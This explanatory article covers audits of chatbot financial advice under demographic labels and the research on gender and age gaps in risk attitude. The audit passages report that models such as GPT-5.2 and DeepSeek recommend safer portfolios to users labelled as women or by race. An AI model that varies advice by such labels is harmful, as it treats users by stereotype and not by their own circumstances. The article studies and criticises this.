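# AI advice based on demographic personas and disputed stereotypes about risk-taking

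## Risk attitudes, personas and what counts as exaggeration

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can give different financial advice to users who describe themselves as women or men, as old or young, or as members of different ethnic groups. The differences often follow a stereotype, most commonly that women take fewer financial risks than men. Economists disagree about how large that difference is in real people, and about how much of it comes from the way they measure it. A model that steers women towards safer investments might therefore reflect a real difference, exaggerate a small one, or show one where people in the same situation show none.

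For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about a thousand American adults write messages asking for investment advice, and left out any that gave away the writer's gender. They sent each remaining message twice to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, once with "I am a man" in front and once with "I am a woman". When the message came from "a woman", the model recommended a lower holding of diversified share funds, by 0.54 percentage points on average.

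One pair of replies cannot reveal an effect that small. When the same researchers ran an identical message through their procedure five times, the recommended percentage in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Two replies to the same message will therefore usually differ by several points, so a screenshot of a chatbot recommending 70% in shares to a man and 60% to a woman proves very little. On those figures, detecting a half-point effect would take roughly a thousand pairs.

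Quartz (2026) reported a much larger gap in a test by Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini, who put the same household's questions to seven chatbots and changed only the race and gender of the head of the household. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, recommended 75% in bonds for the household of an African American man and 30% for the households of a White man and a White woman. Some of the other chatbots gave all three households the same answer. The 45-point gap comes from a different model from GPT-5.2 and a single portfolio question, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

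A demographic label is a word or phrase in a prompt that states a group membership, such as "I am a woman". A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as, or about, a person with stated characteristics. A label-swap audit compares a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the label. The equity share is the percentage of a portfolio held in shares or share funds.

### How many people ask

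Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary a good deal with the wording of the survey question. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, including budgeting and investing. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup poll in which three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used an AI tool, or roughly one adult in seven. The figure was about one in four among the youngest adults and millennials, and 7% among baby boomers. The poll covered 5,075 people in March and April 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026).

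The question matters because about one UK adult in ten asks an AI model for something like financial advice. This follows from two figures in *AI Consumer Research* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. In April 2026, 16% of UK adults were using AI for particular financial tasks, and 61% of those users had it suggest what they should do. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* gives a broader estimate from Lloyds Banking Group, that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or information about money.

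The FCA found that most people who had used AI while shopping for financial products compared its answer with other sources, and fewer than a quarter followed the AI's suggestion. New investors may be less careful. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38% of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone.

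### Measuring risk attitude in people

Risk attitude is how willing a person is to accept uncertain outcomes for a higher expected return. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, a review by the economist Antonio Filippin, illustrates it with a choice between €5 for certain and an even chance of €10 or nothing. Both are worth €5 on average, so a risk-neutral person has no preference. A risk-averse person takes the certain €5, and a risk-seeking person takes the gamble.

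Nobody can observe the attitude itself. Economists infer it from choices, usually for small amounts of real money, and the method they use most often is the Holt-Laury task. A participant makes ten choices between a safer lottery, A, and a riskier one, B. The prizes stay the same from row to row while the chance of the better prize rises from 10% to 100%. At the end the experimenter picks one row at random and plays the chosen lottery for money. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, set out the original ten rows, three of which look like this (the expected values follow from the odds):

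| Row | Option A (safer) | Option B (riskier) | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% chance of $2.00, 60% of $1.60 | 40% chance of $3.85, 60% of $0.10 | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% chance of $2.00, 50% of $1.60 | 50% chance of $3.85, 50% of $0.10 | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 8 | 80% chance of $2.00, 20% of $1.60 | 80% chance of $3.85, 20% of $0.10 | $1.92 | $3.10 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and switches to B at row 5, where B first becomes worth more on average. Someone who still prefers A at row 8 gives up $1.18 in expected value to avoid a one-in-five chance of leaving with ten cents. The score is the number of times a person chooses A, the safer option, and a higher score means more risk aversion. Some participants switch back and forth, or choose A even on row 10, where A pays a certain $2.00 and B a certain $3.85. Researchers have to treat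 those answers as errors.

The Investment Game is closer to what an investor does. A participant splits a sum between a safe account and a gamble that pays two and a half times the stake or nothing, with equal odds. Each euro in the gamble returns €1.25 on average. With €4 to split, a person who stakes half ends up with €7 or €2, and one who stakes everything ends up with €10 or nothing. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking people should both stake everything, so their choices in the game don't distinguish them.

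The Eckel-Grossman lottery choice has the same limitation. People choose once among five lotteries, each with even odds: $16 either way, $24 or $12, $32 or $8, $40 or $4, and $48 or nothing. The average payoff rises with the spread, from $16 to $24, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking people both pick the last lottery and the task can't distinguish them.

In a newer method, the bomb task, participants choose how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box earns ten cents, but one hides a bomb, and collecting it wipes out the earnings. A risk-neutral participant would collect 50 boxes.

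Surveys ask people to rate their own willingness to take risks, in general or in some area such as health or money, instead of using lotteries. The questions are inexpensive to ask, can reach large samples, and cover parts of life that a gamble for a few dollars does not. But the answers depend on how people see themselves and, according to the IZA World of Labor review, are no more stable than the results from lotteries.

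These methods give different estimates of the gap in risk-taking between men and women. Filippin and Crosetto pooled data from 54 published Holt-Laury studies and found a gap of about one-sixth of a standard deviation, less than a third of the gap in the Investment Game and the Eckel-Grossman task.

### What a gap of that size means

The standardised difference, *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose women average 6.0 safe choices in the Holt-Laury task and men average 5.7, with a standard deviation of 1.8 within each group. Then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.8, or one-sixth.

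If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, *d* can be converted into two quantities that are easier to interpret. The first is the overlap between the two bell curves. The curves cross halfway between the means, *d*/2 standard deviations from each, and the area they share is made up of one tail of each curve beyond that point. The overlap is therefore 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The second is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the more cautious group is more cautious than a randomly chosen member of the other group. The difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units, so this probability is Φ(*d*/√2).

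At *d* = 1/6, the two groups' distributions overlap by about 93%. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from the more cautious group is the more cautious of the two about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 43% of the bolder group are more cautious than the average member of the cautious group. At *d* = 0.5, which is closer to the difference found in the Investment Game, the overlap is about 80% and the person from the more cautious group is the more cautious of the two about 64% of the time.

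The IZA World of Labor review puts the chance that a random woman is more risk averse than a random man at about 60%, based on the experimental results that economists usually cite for a gender gap. This corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.36, which is consistent with the review's statement that gender accounts for 3–4% of the variation in risk aversion. At *d* = 1/6, gender would account for less than 1%. These conversions are approximate, because Holt-Laury scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and everyone who is risk-neutral or risk-seeking should invest 100% in the Investment Game. They are still accurate enough to show that gender is a very weak predictor of any one person's attitude to risk, even on the tasks with the largest gaps.

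### Attribution, role-play and advice

Researchers give models three kinds of task. In an attribution task, the model estimates a described person's risk attitude, for example by rating a 35-year-old female teacher's willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a role-play task, the model makes choices as if it were that teacher, perhaps working through the ten Holt-Laury rows. In an advice task, the model recommends a choice to her.

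A gap between women and men in an attribution task is a claim about the world, so researchers can check it against measurements of people. Even if the gap is correct on average, it can be a poor guide to the teacher's own attitude to risk.

A gap between role-played women and men may be accurate simulation. Social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents want the simulated women and men to differ by as much as real ones do, so a model that shows no gap where people show one is inaccurate. The simulation should also reproduce the overlap between the groups as well as the average gap, and at *d* = 1/6 the groups overlap almost completely. A model that has every simulated woman make six safe choices and every simulated man five loses that overlap.

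In a typical experiment on gaps in advice, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) described a thousand hypothetical clients to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and had each model choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. The descriptions varied nine attributes, including stated risk tolerance, time horizon, income, gender and ethnicity. Stated risk tolerance and time horizon drove most of the choices, and only Claude's choices varied with gender. The paper holds that gender and ethnicity should make no difference once the model has the client's financial profile, even if they correlate with risk tolerance in the population.

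That argument is strongest when the client has stated a risk tolerance, because the label then adds little. It is weaker for the brief messages people often write, which may not mention risk, because a statistician could argue that a model with no better information should use whatever it has, including gender. By the calculation above, though, the label removes less than 1% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) at *d* = 1/6, and the model could ask the client instead.

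In law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. Suitability is an adviser's duty to fit a recommendation to the individual client's circumstances, aims and risk tolerance.

### Four possible results

A model's gap between groups can match the human gap, exceed it, fall short of it or reverse it. The two match if they agree within the margin of error of both. A larger gap in the model is exaggeration, provided the human figure comes from a comparable task. A smaller one understates the difference. In a reversal, the model treats the group that is actually more cautious as the bolder one. Where people show no gap, as Filippin and Crosetto report for the bomb task, any gap in the model that is more than noise counts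 as exaggeration.

The condition about comparable tasks matters because the size of the human gender gap depends on the task. A model whose role-played women and men differ by *d* = 0.35 would double the human gap found with the Holt-Laury task but understate the one found with the Investment Game. A claim of exaggeration is therefore only as reliable as the human estimate it uses, and the models' answers need to come from the same task as the people's.

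It is harder to tell whether advice exaggerates a difference, because there is no lottery score to compare it with. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, found that 33 models advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in share funds than men when one word of the prompt changed. That gap could be larger or smaller than the one between real women and men, depending on whether it is compared with what people hold, what they say they want or what human advisers tell them. Even an exact match would not explain why a woman who wants to take risks should get the average woman's portfolio.

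## Laboratory experiments on gender and risk-taking in people

By about 2010, most experimental economists considered it settled that women are more risk averse than men. The broadest support came from psychology. *Gender differences in risk taking* (Byrnes, Miller and Schafer, 1999), a meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of 150 studies and sorted the risks into 16 types. Men took significantly more risk on average in 14 of them. The risks included smoking, driving and gambling, and some of the evidence was self-reported. Filippin and Crosetto point out that most of the differences were small and that some of the studies found the reverse.

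Economists reached a similar conclusion from experiments with lotteries and investments, which Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (2008) and Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy (2009) reviewed. But the two reviews covered few studies (16 and 10 respectively, with three in common), and both combined results from different tasks.

In *Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (2012), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy compared experiments that all used the same task, the Investment Game. In most of them, men put more into the gamble than women did, usually by 10–15% of the money available to invest. The pattern held in laboratories and in the field, at different stakes and in different countries, and only one study showed no gap. The Eckel-Grossman lottery choice produces a gap almost as reliably.

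### Fifty-four replications of the Holt-Laury task

Filippin and Crosetto were the first to review gender differences in the Holt-Laury task. They started from the 528 published papers that had cited the original 2002 article by January 2013. Only 20 of them gave results by gender. Three found a significant gap, two had mixed results and 15 found no significant difference. The original experiment found a gap at low stakes but none when the prizes were 20 times larger.

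Twenty papers are a poor sample of the research because most experimenters used the task as a side measure in studies of auctions, tournaments or trust and had no reason to write about gender. Filippin and Crosetto therefore asked the researchers for their data. They identified 94 suitable published replications and obtained results for 54, covering about 7,000 people. Thirty-three of those articles did not report results by gender.

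Women made more safe choices on average in 41 of the 54 studies, and men did in 12. The gap was statistically significant in only five studies, and women were more cautious in all five. Filippin and Crosetto pooled the individual data they had for 5,807 people whose answers were consistent. Women averaged 5.78 safe choices and men 5.46, with a standard deviation of 1.89, which gives a gap of one-sixth of a standard deviation.

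The gap was significant in fewer than 10% of studies, but that doesn't show it was absent in the rest. A typical experiment has 100 to 150 participants. With 125, half of them women, a study has about a 16% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* = 0.17 at the usual 5% level, and it would need more than a thousand for an 80% chance. If the true gap were 0.55, the average that Filippin and Crosetto calculated for both the Investment Game and the Eckel-Grossman task, about 87% of studies with 125 participants would detect it. Five significant results out of 54 are therefore compatible with a very small gap, but far too few for a medium-sized one.

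Confusion about the task doesn't seem to explain the result. About one participant in six gave inconsistent answers, women slightly more often than men (17% versus 14%). The pooled figure of 0.17 excludes these participants. Filippin and Crosetto also found a small gap when they fitted a statistical model that includes most of them and allows for mistakes. In most versions of the model, women's choices were less erratic than men's, which counts against the idea that women choose the safer lottery because they are less comfortable with numbers.

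Even the small gap may not reflect a difference in how much women and men dislike risk. Many people treat a 10% chance as if it were larger than it is, and a 90% chance as if it were smaller. When Filippin and Crosetto allowed for this in their model, the difference in risk aversion between women and men was no longer significant. Some versions of the model instead showed a difference in how the two groups weighed the odds. The estimates varied a good deal with the technical assumptions, so this explanation is only a possibility.

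### Why the gap depends on the task

The table sets out how the tasks differ, with the gaps that Filippin and Crosetto report.

| Task | Can a participant be sure of some money? | Are the odds always 50-50? | Gap between women and men (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Game | Yes | Yes | 0.55 |
| Eckel-Grossman lottery choice | Yes | Yes | 0.55 |
| List of rising safe amounts, each against the same 50-50 lottery | Yes | Yes | About 0.35 in three studies, no gap in two others |
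| Holt-Laury task | Only the lower prize of the safer lottery, which is easy to overlook | No | 0.17 |
| Bomb task | No | No | None found |

Filippin and Crosetto reject the explanation that the Holt-Laury task is harder and produces noisier answers, which would shrink *d*. After they removed inconsistent participants, the average score divided by its standard deviation was 3.3 in the Holt-Laury task, compared with 2.1 in the Investment Game and 2.4 in the Eckel-Grossman task. That ratio depends partly on how each task is scored, so it isn't a clean measure of noise. Their better evidence is a simulation in which computer-generated participants with known preferences faced the same choices. The simulated choices varied about as much as those of real people, which suggests there was little extra noise.

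They also reject the idea that the gap is an artefact of tasks that can't tell risk-neutral people from risk-seeking ones. That explanation would require women to take more risk than men among risk-seekers, a difference that a task covering only risk aversion would miss. In the Holt-Laury data, women were slightly more cautious across the whole range.

That leaves two task features that could explain the gender gap. The first is a safe option. People often give extra weight to a certain outcome, and if women do this more than men, a gap will appear when a task includes one. The second is fixed 50-50 odds. These are hard to misjudge, whereas choices in a task with changing odds reflect errors about probability as well as attitudes to risk. The Investment Game and the Eckel-Grossman task have both features and the bomb task has neither, so existing studies could not separate their effects.

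In *Safe options and gender differences in risk attitudes*, Crosetto and Filippin (2023) directly tested the effect of a safe option with 1,085 participants in Jena, Germany. Each person did one task once, either the standard version of the Holt-Laury, bomb or Eckel-Grossman task or a version with a safe option added or removed and everything else kept as similar as possible.

In the Holt-Laury task, the researchers replaced each safer lottery with a certain sum of about the same value. The gender gap rose from a nonsignificant *d* = 0.19 to a significant 0.43. In the bomb task, they guaranteed that the first 25 boxes were harmless, so anyone could take €2.50 without risk. The gap rose from zero to about 0.25, just short of significance on the test they used throughout (*p* = 0.079). Women's average stayed at about 47 boxes, while men's rose from 46 to 50. The safe option therefore seems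 to have led men to take more risk, which would be unexpected if women were simply drawn to certainty.

In the standard Eckel-Grossman task, 20.5% of women and about 6% of men chose the lottery that pays €4 for certain. When that lottery became slightly risky, paying €4.50 or €3.60, the share of women choosing it fell to 14.3%. The overall difference between women and men remained highly significant, so the safe option can't be the gap's only cause.

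The evidence that including a safe option contributes to the gender gap is suggestive at best. A gap that is significant in one version of a task but not in another does not show that the versions differ. With about 150 people in each version of the Holt-Laury task, a rise in the gap from 0.19 to 0.43 is only about one standard error. When Crosetto and Filippin compared all three tasks on a common scale of risk aversion, the safe option widened the gap in each, but the effect was not statistically significant. They did not test whether the fixed 50-50 odds affected the gap.

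### Nelson's critique

In *Not-So-Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (2013), Julie Nelson, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, re-examined the studies in Charness and Gneezy's review. Nelson distinguishes two claims about gender differences. One is that the average man invests more than the average woman, which can be true even if many women are bold and many men are cautious. The other is that almost any man will invest more than almost any woman. Nelson suggests that *d* would have to be at least 3 to support the second claim. At *d* = 3, the man would invest more in 98% of random pairs of one man and one woman, compared with 76% at *d* = 1.

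For ten of the 14 studies in their review, Charness and Gneezy compared men's and women's averages without testing whether chance could explain the difference or showing how much people of the same sex varied. Nelson calculated the standardized difference between the averages (*d*) wherever the data allowed. The values ranged from −0.02 to 1.24, and in several studies the difference was not significant. Charness and Gneezy's own 2010 experiment had an overall *d* of 0.56, but the values for its eight versions ranged from 0.05 to 1.27. Such wide variation is unsurprising because each version included only six to ten women.

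In an earlier experiment by Charness and Gneezy, wording affected investment more than gender did. Participants played one of two versions of the Investment Game with slightly different wording. Men invested 48% of their money on average and women 33% under the first wording, compared with 90% and 74% under the second. The change of wording shifted investments by 1.64 standard deviations, while the gap between men and women was 0.45 and not significant. The groups had only about 14 people each, but the effect of wording was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

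Nelson also accuses researchers of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and publish what fits one's expectations. In reviewing an experiment by Seda Ertac and Mehmet Gurdal, for example, Charness and Gneezy used only the decisions in which the gamble made money on average, where *d* was 0.75, and wrote that the other decisions showed a similar difference. Nelson calculated that *d* was 0.17, and not significant, when the gamble lost money on average. In other studies that the review counted as evidence that men take more risks, women invested more in some versions of the experiment.

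Many papers leave out the information readers need to judge the size of a gender difference. *A Feminist Review of Behavioral Economic Research on Gender Differences* covers 208 articles, but effect sizes could be calculated for only 81 studies. Without an effect size, a significant difference between averages is easily restated as "women are more risk averse than men," which many readers will take to be about women individually. Nelson notes that some researchers have recommended separate financial advice for the two sexes, despite the large overlap between them.

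### Whether researchers left out inconvenient results

Reviews of published results will exaggerate the gender gap if experimenters tend to report a gap when they find one and leave out the result when they don't. One reason to suspect this is that when Lisa Anderson and Beth Freeborn found no gap in a 2010 experiment, they wrote that their participants might be atypical.

Crosetto, Filippin and Heider, in *A Study of Outcome Reporting Bias Using Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, used the Holt-Laury data to check whether researchers reported gender results selectively. They had the raw results of many experiments whose published articles did not mention gender. Of the 21 articles that gave results by gender, three had a significant gap (14%). Of the 36 that gave none but whose data they had, four had one (11%). The difference between these rates could easily be chance (*p* = 0.70). Researchers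 were more likely to report results by gender when their paper was mainly about risk attitudes and when more of its authors were women, but neither tendency depended on the results.

There were only seven significant results, so the test could have detected only severe bias. It also covers a task that most of the researchers used for background information, which gave them little reason to hide a null result. Nelson mainly criticises studies whose subject is gender and risk, and the way reviewers summarise them. Crosetto and colleagues give some reassurance about the Holt-Laury studies, but their test does not address whether selective reporting has inflated the gap of 0.55 in the other two tasks.

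### Replies from those who think the difference is real

One argument that men take more risks on average is that experiments usually find a difference in that direction. In Charness and Gneezy's 2010 experiment, men invested more on average in all eight versions. If men and women behaved alike, either sex would be about equally likely to invest more in each version, and the chance of one sex leading in all eight would be roughly 2 in 256, or less than 1%. The count is therefore decent evidence that a gap exists, though it doesn't measure the gap's size. Nelson objects to counting results like these when most of them are not individually significant, but this calculation shows that the objection goes too far. Crosetto and colleagues apply the same kind of test to the Holt-Laury studies and find that women were more cautious in about three-quarters of them, too many for chance to be a plausible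 explanation.

Charness and several co-authors replied to the Holt-Laury findings in 2018 with another experiment. They suspected that a list of ten choices with changing odds is complicated enough to hide a real gender difference, so they gave each participant only one row of the list. A gender gap appeared in some rows. They concluded that the full task obscures a difference that appears in simpler decisions.

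The bomb task is a problem for the complexity explanation because it is simple and shows no gender gap, as Filippin notes in a review for IZA World of Labor. Crosetto and Filippin also asked their participants to rate the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 10. Every group's average was below 3, and people found the Holt-Laury task about as easy as the others. Complexity may still account for part of the pattern, but it can't explain why the bomb task and the Eckel-Grossman task, both rated easy, give such different results.

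The same participants also rated their own willingness to take risks. Women rated themselves lower than men in all six groups, significantly lower in five. That includes the people who did the standard bomb task, in which men's and women's choices were indistinguishable. Someone who believes in a general difference could say the bomb task fails to detect it, while a sceptic could answer that people describe themselves in line with what others expect of their sex. Women also rate themselves as more cautious in much larger surveys, but the same two explanations are possible there.

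### Biology and upbringing

The usual evolutionary explanation starts from parental investment, the time and energy that each parent puts into a child. A woman's likely number of children rises roughly in line with her resources. A man who beats his rivals can have children with several women, so a gamble that usually fails but occasionally brings a large gain may give him more children on average. On this account, natural selection favoured men who took risks. Crosetto and Filippin describe a competing version, in which men evolved to care about doing better than other men, while women evolved to care about how well they did in absolute terms. Men's willingness to gamble should then depend more than women's on what they know about other people's results. Most lottery experiments don't vary that information, so they can't distinguish between the two accounts.

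Charness and Gneezy suggested that exposure to testosterone before birth might contribute to the gender gap in risk-taking. Some early studies found that men with more testosterone took more financial risks, but others found no such link.

Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, combined 52 studies with a total sample of 17,340. The average correlation between testosterone and risk-taking was −0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.043 to 0.039). Even at the ends of that interval, testosterone would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in risk-taking. The correlation did not differ significantly between men and women.

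More than half of the 94 measurements in the meta-analysis used finger lengths as a stand-in for exposure to testosterone before birth, a method that large studies have cast doubt on. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the studies that measured testosterone in saliva or blood, or gave it to participants, and got essentially the same results. Lottery tasks, including Holt-Laury, were the one exception to the null result, with a correlation of 0.09. That correlation explains less than 1% of the variation and may well be due to chance, since the type of task made no significant difference overall.

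Two randomised trials published too late for the meta-analysis had similar results. In 2025 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that a nasal dose of testosterone had no effect, compared with a placebo, on the risks a large sample of men took in economic tasks. In a 2024 trial, weekly injections over 28 days of severe dieting raised young men's testosterone substantially without consistently changing how much risk they took. These trials are better evidence about cause than correlations, but neither tested exposure before birth. Very few studies have looked at short-term surges during competition, which some researchers think matter more than a person's usual level.

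Upbringing and circumstances also appear to affect the gap. Binglin Gong and Chun-Lei Yang ran the Investment Game in China among the Mosuo, who trace descent through the mother, and the Yi, who are patriarchal. Men invested more than women in both groups, but on Nelson's calculations the gap was 0.68 among the Mosuo and 1.24 among the Yi. Yi women invested only 4% of their money on average. Gneezy and others had earlier studied one matrilineal and one patriarchal society and found no gap overall. In other experiments, girls at single-sex schools and women in all-female university tutorials took more risks than those in mixed groups.

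Expectations in the laboratory may also matter. Priyanka Carr and Claude Steele gave participants a lottery exercise, calling it a maths problem for some and a puzzle for others. The first group stated their gender before starting and the second group afterwards. The gender gap in risk-taking was far smaller in the puzzle group. Nelson takes this as a sign that the stereotype of risk-taking as masculine could be producing a substantial part of the difference.

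In *The gender reference point gap*, Levy et al. (2024) investigated whether gender differences in risk-taking could stem from reference points, the sums of money against which people judge whether they have won or lost. They estimated men's and women's reference points in a paid experiment with 579 people who resembled the US population in several respects. If men and women compare a prize with different sums, the same lottery could look like a likely gain to one and a likely loss to the other, and their choices would differ even if they disliked risk equally.

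### What researchers agree and disagree about

Nelson and Charness would both accept that men on average take somewhat more risk than women in the Investment Game. Filippin and Crosetto found a much smaller difference in the same direction in the Holt-Laury task. The dispute about size depends on which task measures people's real attitude to risk, and Filippin and Crosetto say they can't answer that. The IZA World of Labor review still describes risk attitudes as mainly innate. The testosterone studies don't rule that out, but they weaken the biological explanation that has received the most attention.

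How far the gap extends beyond the laboratory is just as uncertain. The average stake in these experiments is around $12, and most participants in the Holt-Laury studies that reported gender were students. People who avoid risk with such small sums may or may not do so with larger ones, such as a pension.

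## Surveys and household data on age, ethnicity and country

Large surveys can show whether the gender gap found in laboratory tasks also appears across whole populations, and how much risk attitudes differ by age, ethnicity and country.

*Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) uses the 2004 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with 22,019 adult respondents. People rated their willingness to take risks in general from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"), then did the same for driving, money, sport, career and health. They were most cautious about money, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.4 for risks in general.

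To check whether the ratings predict behaviour, the researchers sent interviewers to the homes of 450 other Germans. Each person made 20 choices between a lottery, with an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a certain sum that rose from €0 to €190. One in seven received the outcome of one of their choices. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks gave up the lottery at higher certain sums. The link is reliable but weak, as the self-ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in lottery choices, based on the published regression figures.

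### The gender gap in surveys

German men rated their general willingness to take risks at 4.9 on average and women at 4.0, a gap of about 0.40 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time, close to the 60% that IZA World of Labor gives for laboratory results.

The gap falls from 0.40 to about 0.25 when women are compared with men of the same age and height. Taller people of both sexes report more willingness to take risks, and men are taller on average. If a prompt states only that the user is a woman, a model can at best base its advice on the average woman, so 0.40 is the relevant human gap. If the prompt also states her age, income and education, the fair comparison is with men who match her on all three.

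A much larger survey found a smaller gap. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. Its measure of risk-taking combined a self-rating with five hypothetical choices between a 50-50 lottery and a certain sum. Each answer determined the next sum, which narrowed down the amount a person considered as good as the lottery. The researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median income.

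Women scored 0.17 standard deviations lower than men of the same age, country and self-rated maths ability. Women were more cautious than men in 95% of countries, and the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in about four-fifths of those. The gap is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance or to one culture because it runs in the same direction in so many countries.

Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, found that the gap was larger in richer countries (a correlation of 0.37 with income per head) and in more gender-equal ones (0.34). They argue that people express their own preferences more freely when they have money and equal rights. If traditional gender roles caused the gap, they would expect it to be smaller in more equal countries.

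More recent evidence complicates that argument. *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality are smaller among younger cohorts* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2026) compares people born in different decades within the same country. In the Global Preferences Survey, the gender gap in risk-taking shrank by about 0.02 standard deviations per decade of birth. In the World Values Survey, another international survey, it shrank by about 0.01, but only after adjusting for age. The decline was weaker in rich countries. The paper also cites a study by Berggren and Bergh (2025) that found the link between equality and larger gender gaps disappeared among culturally similar countries.

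Part of the decline may come from the method. Kotschy and Sunde measured each gap as an absolute difference, ignoring its direction, so random error tends to make the gap look larger. The error is greatest where a survey reached few people, as is likely for the oldest. If the true gap is 0.17 and a country's sample has 20 men and 20 women born in the 1930s, the expected absolute difference is about 0.29. They found similar results when they gave small groups less weight, but this weighting doesn't remove the bias.

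### Age

In surveys, willingness to take risks differs more between young and old adults than between women and men. Falk and colleagues estimate that a 65-year-old scores about 0.47 standard deviations lower than an otherwise similar 25-year-old. The decline is steeper after 45.

The German figures show how much these differences depend on what researchers hold constant. The table converts the figures to standard deviations. The basic comparison controls for gender, age, height and parents' education. The full comparison also controls for income, wealth, the person's own education, job, health, family and religion.

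| Difference in self-rated willingness to take risks | Basic comparison | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Men above women, in general | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Men above women, with money | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 40 years younger, in general | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 40 years younger, with money | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The additional controls leave the gender gap intact, and slightly widen it for financial risk-taking, but remove about two-fifths of the age difference in general risk-taking. Older people differ from younger ones in health, work and family. Some of those differences may cause caution, and others may result from it. For instance, a person who avoids risk may choose a safer job, so the comparison with the additional controls isn't necessarily better.

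*Propensity for Risk Taking* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) examined how risk-taking varies with age in 77 countries, using answers from 147,118 people to the World Values Survey. Respondents said how much they resembled someone for whom "adventure and taking risks are important". Resemblance fell with age in nearly every country, but by very different amounts. The decline in the United States was about 20 times as steep as in Nigeria, and Bahrain had none. The decline tended to be flatter in countries with more hardship, measured by indicators such as infant mortality, homicide and income per head. The gender gap averaged 0.23 standard deviations and was also smaller where hardship was greater.

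The question asks how much people identify with an adventurous person, so it is a poor guide to financial risk. Someone can lose interest in adventure and still be comfortable with a volatile pension fund. Parents and married people also identified less with the adventurous person, and adjusting for family, education and employment reduced the age effect by more than a quarter.

None of this shows that growing older makes people cautious. Someone who was 70 in 2012 was born in 1942, and may have been cautious since a childhood in wartime or its aftermath. A single survey can't separate the effect of age from that of birth cohort. Repeated surveys help, because researchers can observe people born in the same years at 40 and again at 60, but the economy and the news will have changed in between. Since age is the survey year minus the birth year, researchers can't separate the effects of age,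 birth cohort and survey year without an extra assumption, however much data they have. Kotschy and Sunde cite earlier research in which different cohorts followed similar age patterns, which supports a real effect of ageing.

Cognitive decline may also explain why older people are less willing to take risks. In Falk and colleagues' data, people who rated themselves worse at maths were less willing to take risks. A difference of about four points on the 11-point maths scale was associated with as large a difference in risk-taking as that between men and women. An older person who finds a gamble harder to evaluate may choose the certain sum because it is easier to understand. Self-rated maths ability is only a rough measure of cognitive decline, since people may not notice their own.

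Behavioural tasks give a less consistent picture than self-ratings, and Mata and colleagues note that only a few tasks show older people taking less risk. But *Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016), a study of German adults, found that average behaviour in tasks changed with age in much the same way as average self-ratings, even though the two were only weakly correlated. Both averages can fall with age even if the people who call themselves bold are mostly not the ones who gamble in the tasks. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, co-author Gregory Samanez-Larkin called the belief that risk-taking changes dramatically with age an unfounded generalisation. A gap of half a standard deviation is consistent with his view, since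 a random 65-year-old would be more cautious than a random 25-year-old about 63% of the time.

### Countries

A person's nationality is a weak guide to their attitude to risk. In the Global Preferences Survey, 9% of the variation in risk-taking was between countries and the rest was between people in the same country. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error. Correcting for it, using the reliability that Falk and colleagues consider typical of such questions, would raise the countries' share to between 15% and 18%.

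Some regions still differ widely in average risk tolerance. Sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.34 standard deviations above the world average, the United States, Canada and Australia together 0.15 above, South and East Asia 0.10 below and Western Europe 0.11 below. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East. This order does not fit the expectation that poorer populations are more cautious.

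Other surveys rank countries differently. Across 47 countries, the correlation between this measure and the World Values Survey question about adventure was only 0.32. A model's ranking of countries could therefore match one survey and contradict another. Translation and differences in how people use a rating scale could account for some of the disagreement between surveys.

### Ethnicity

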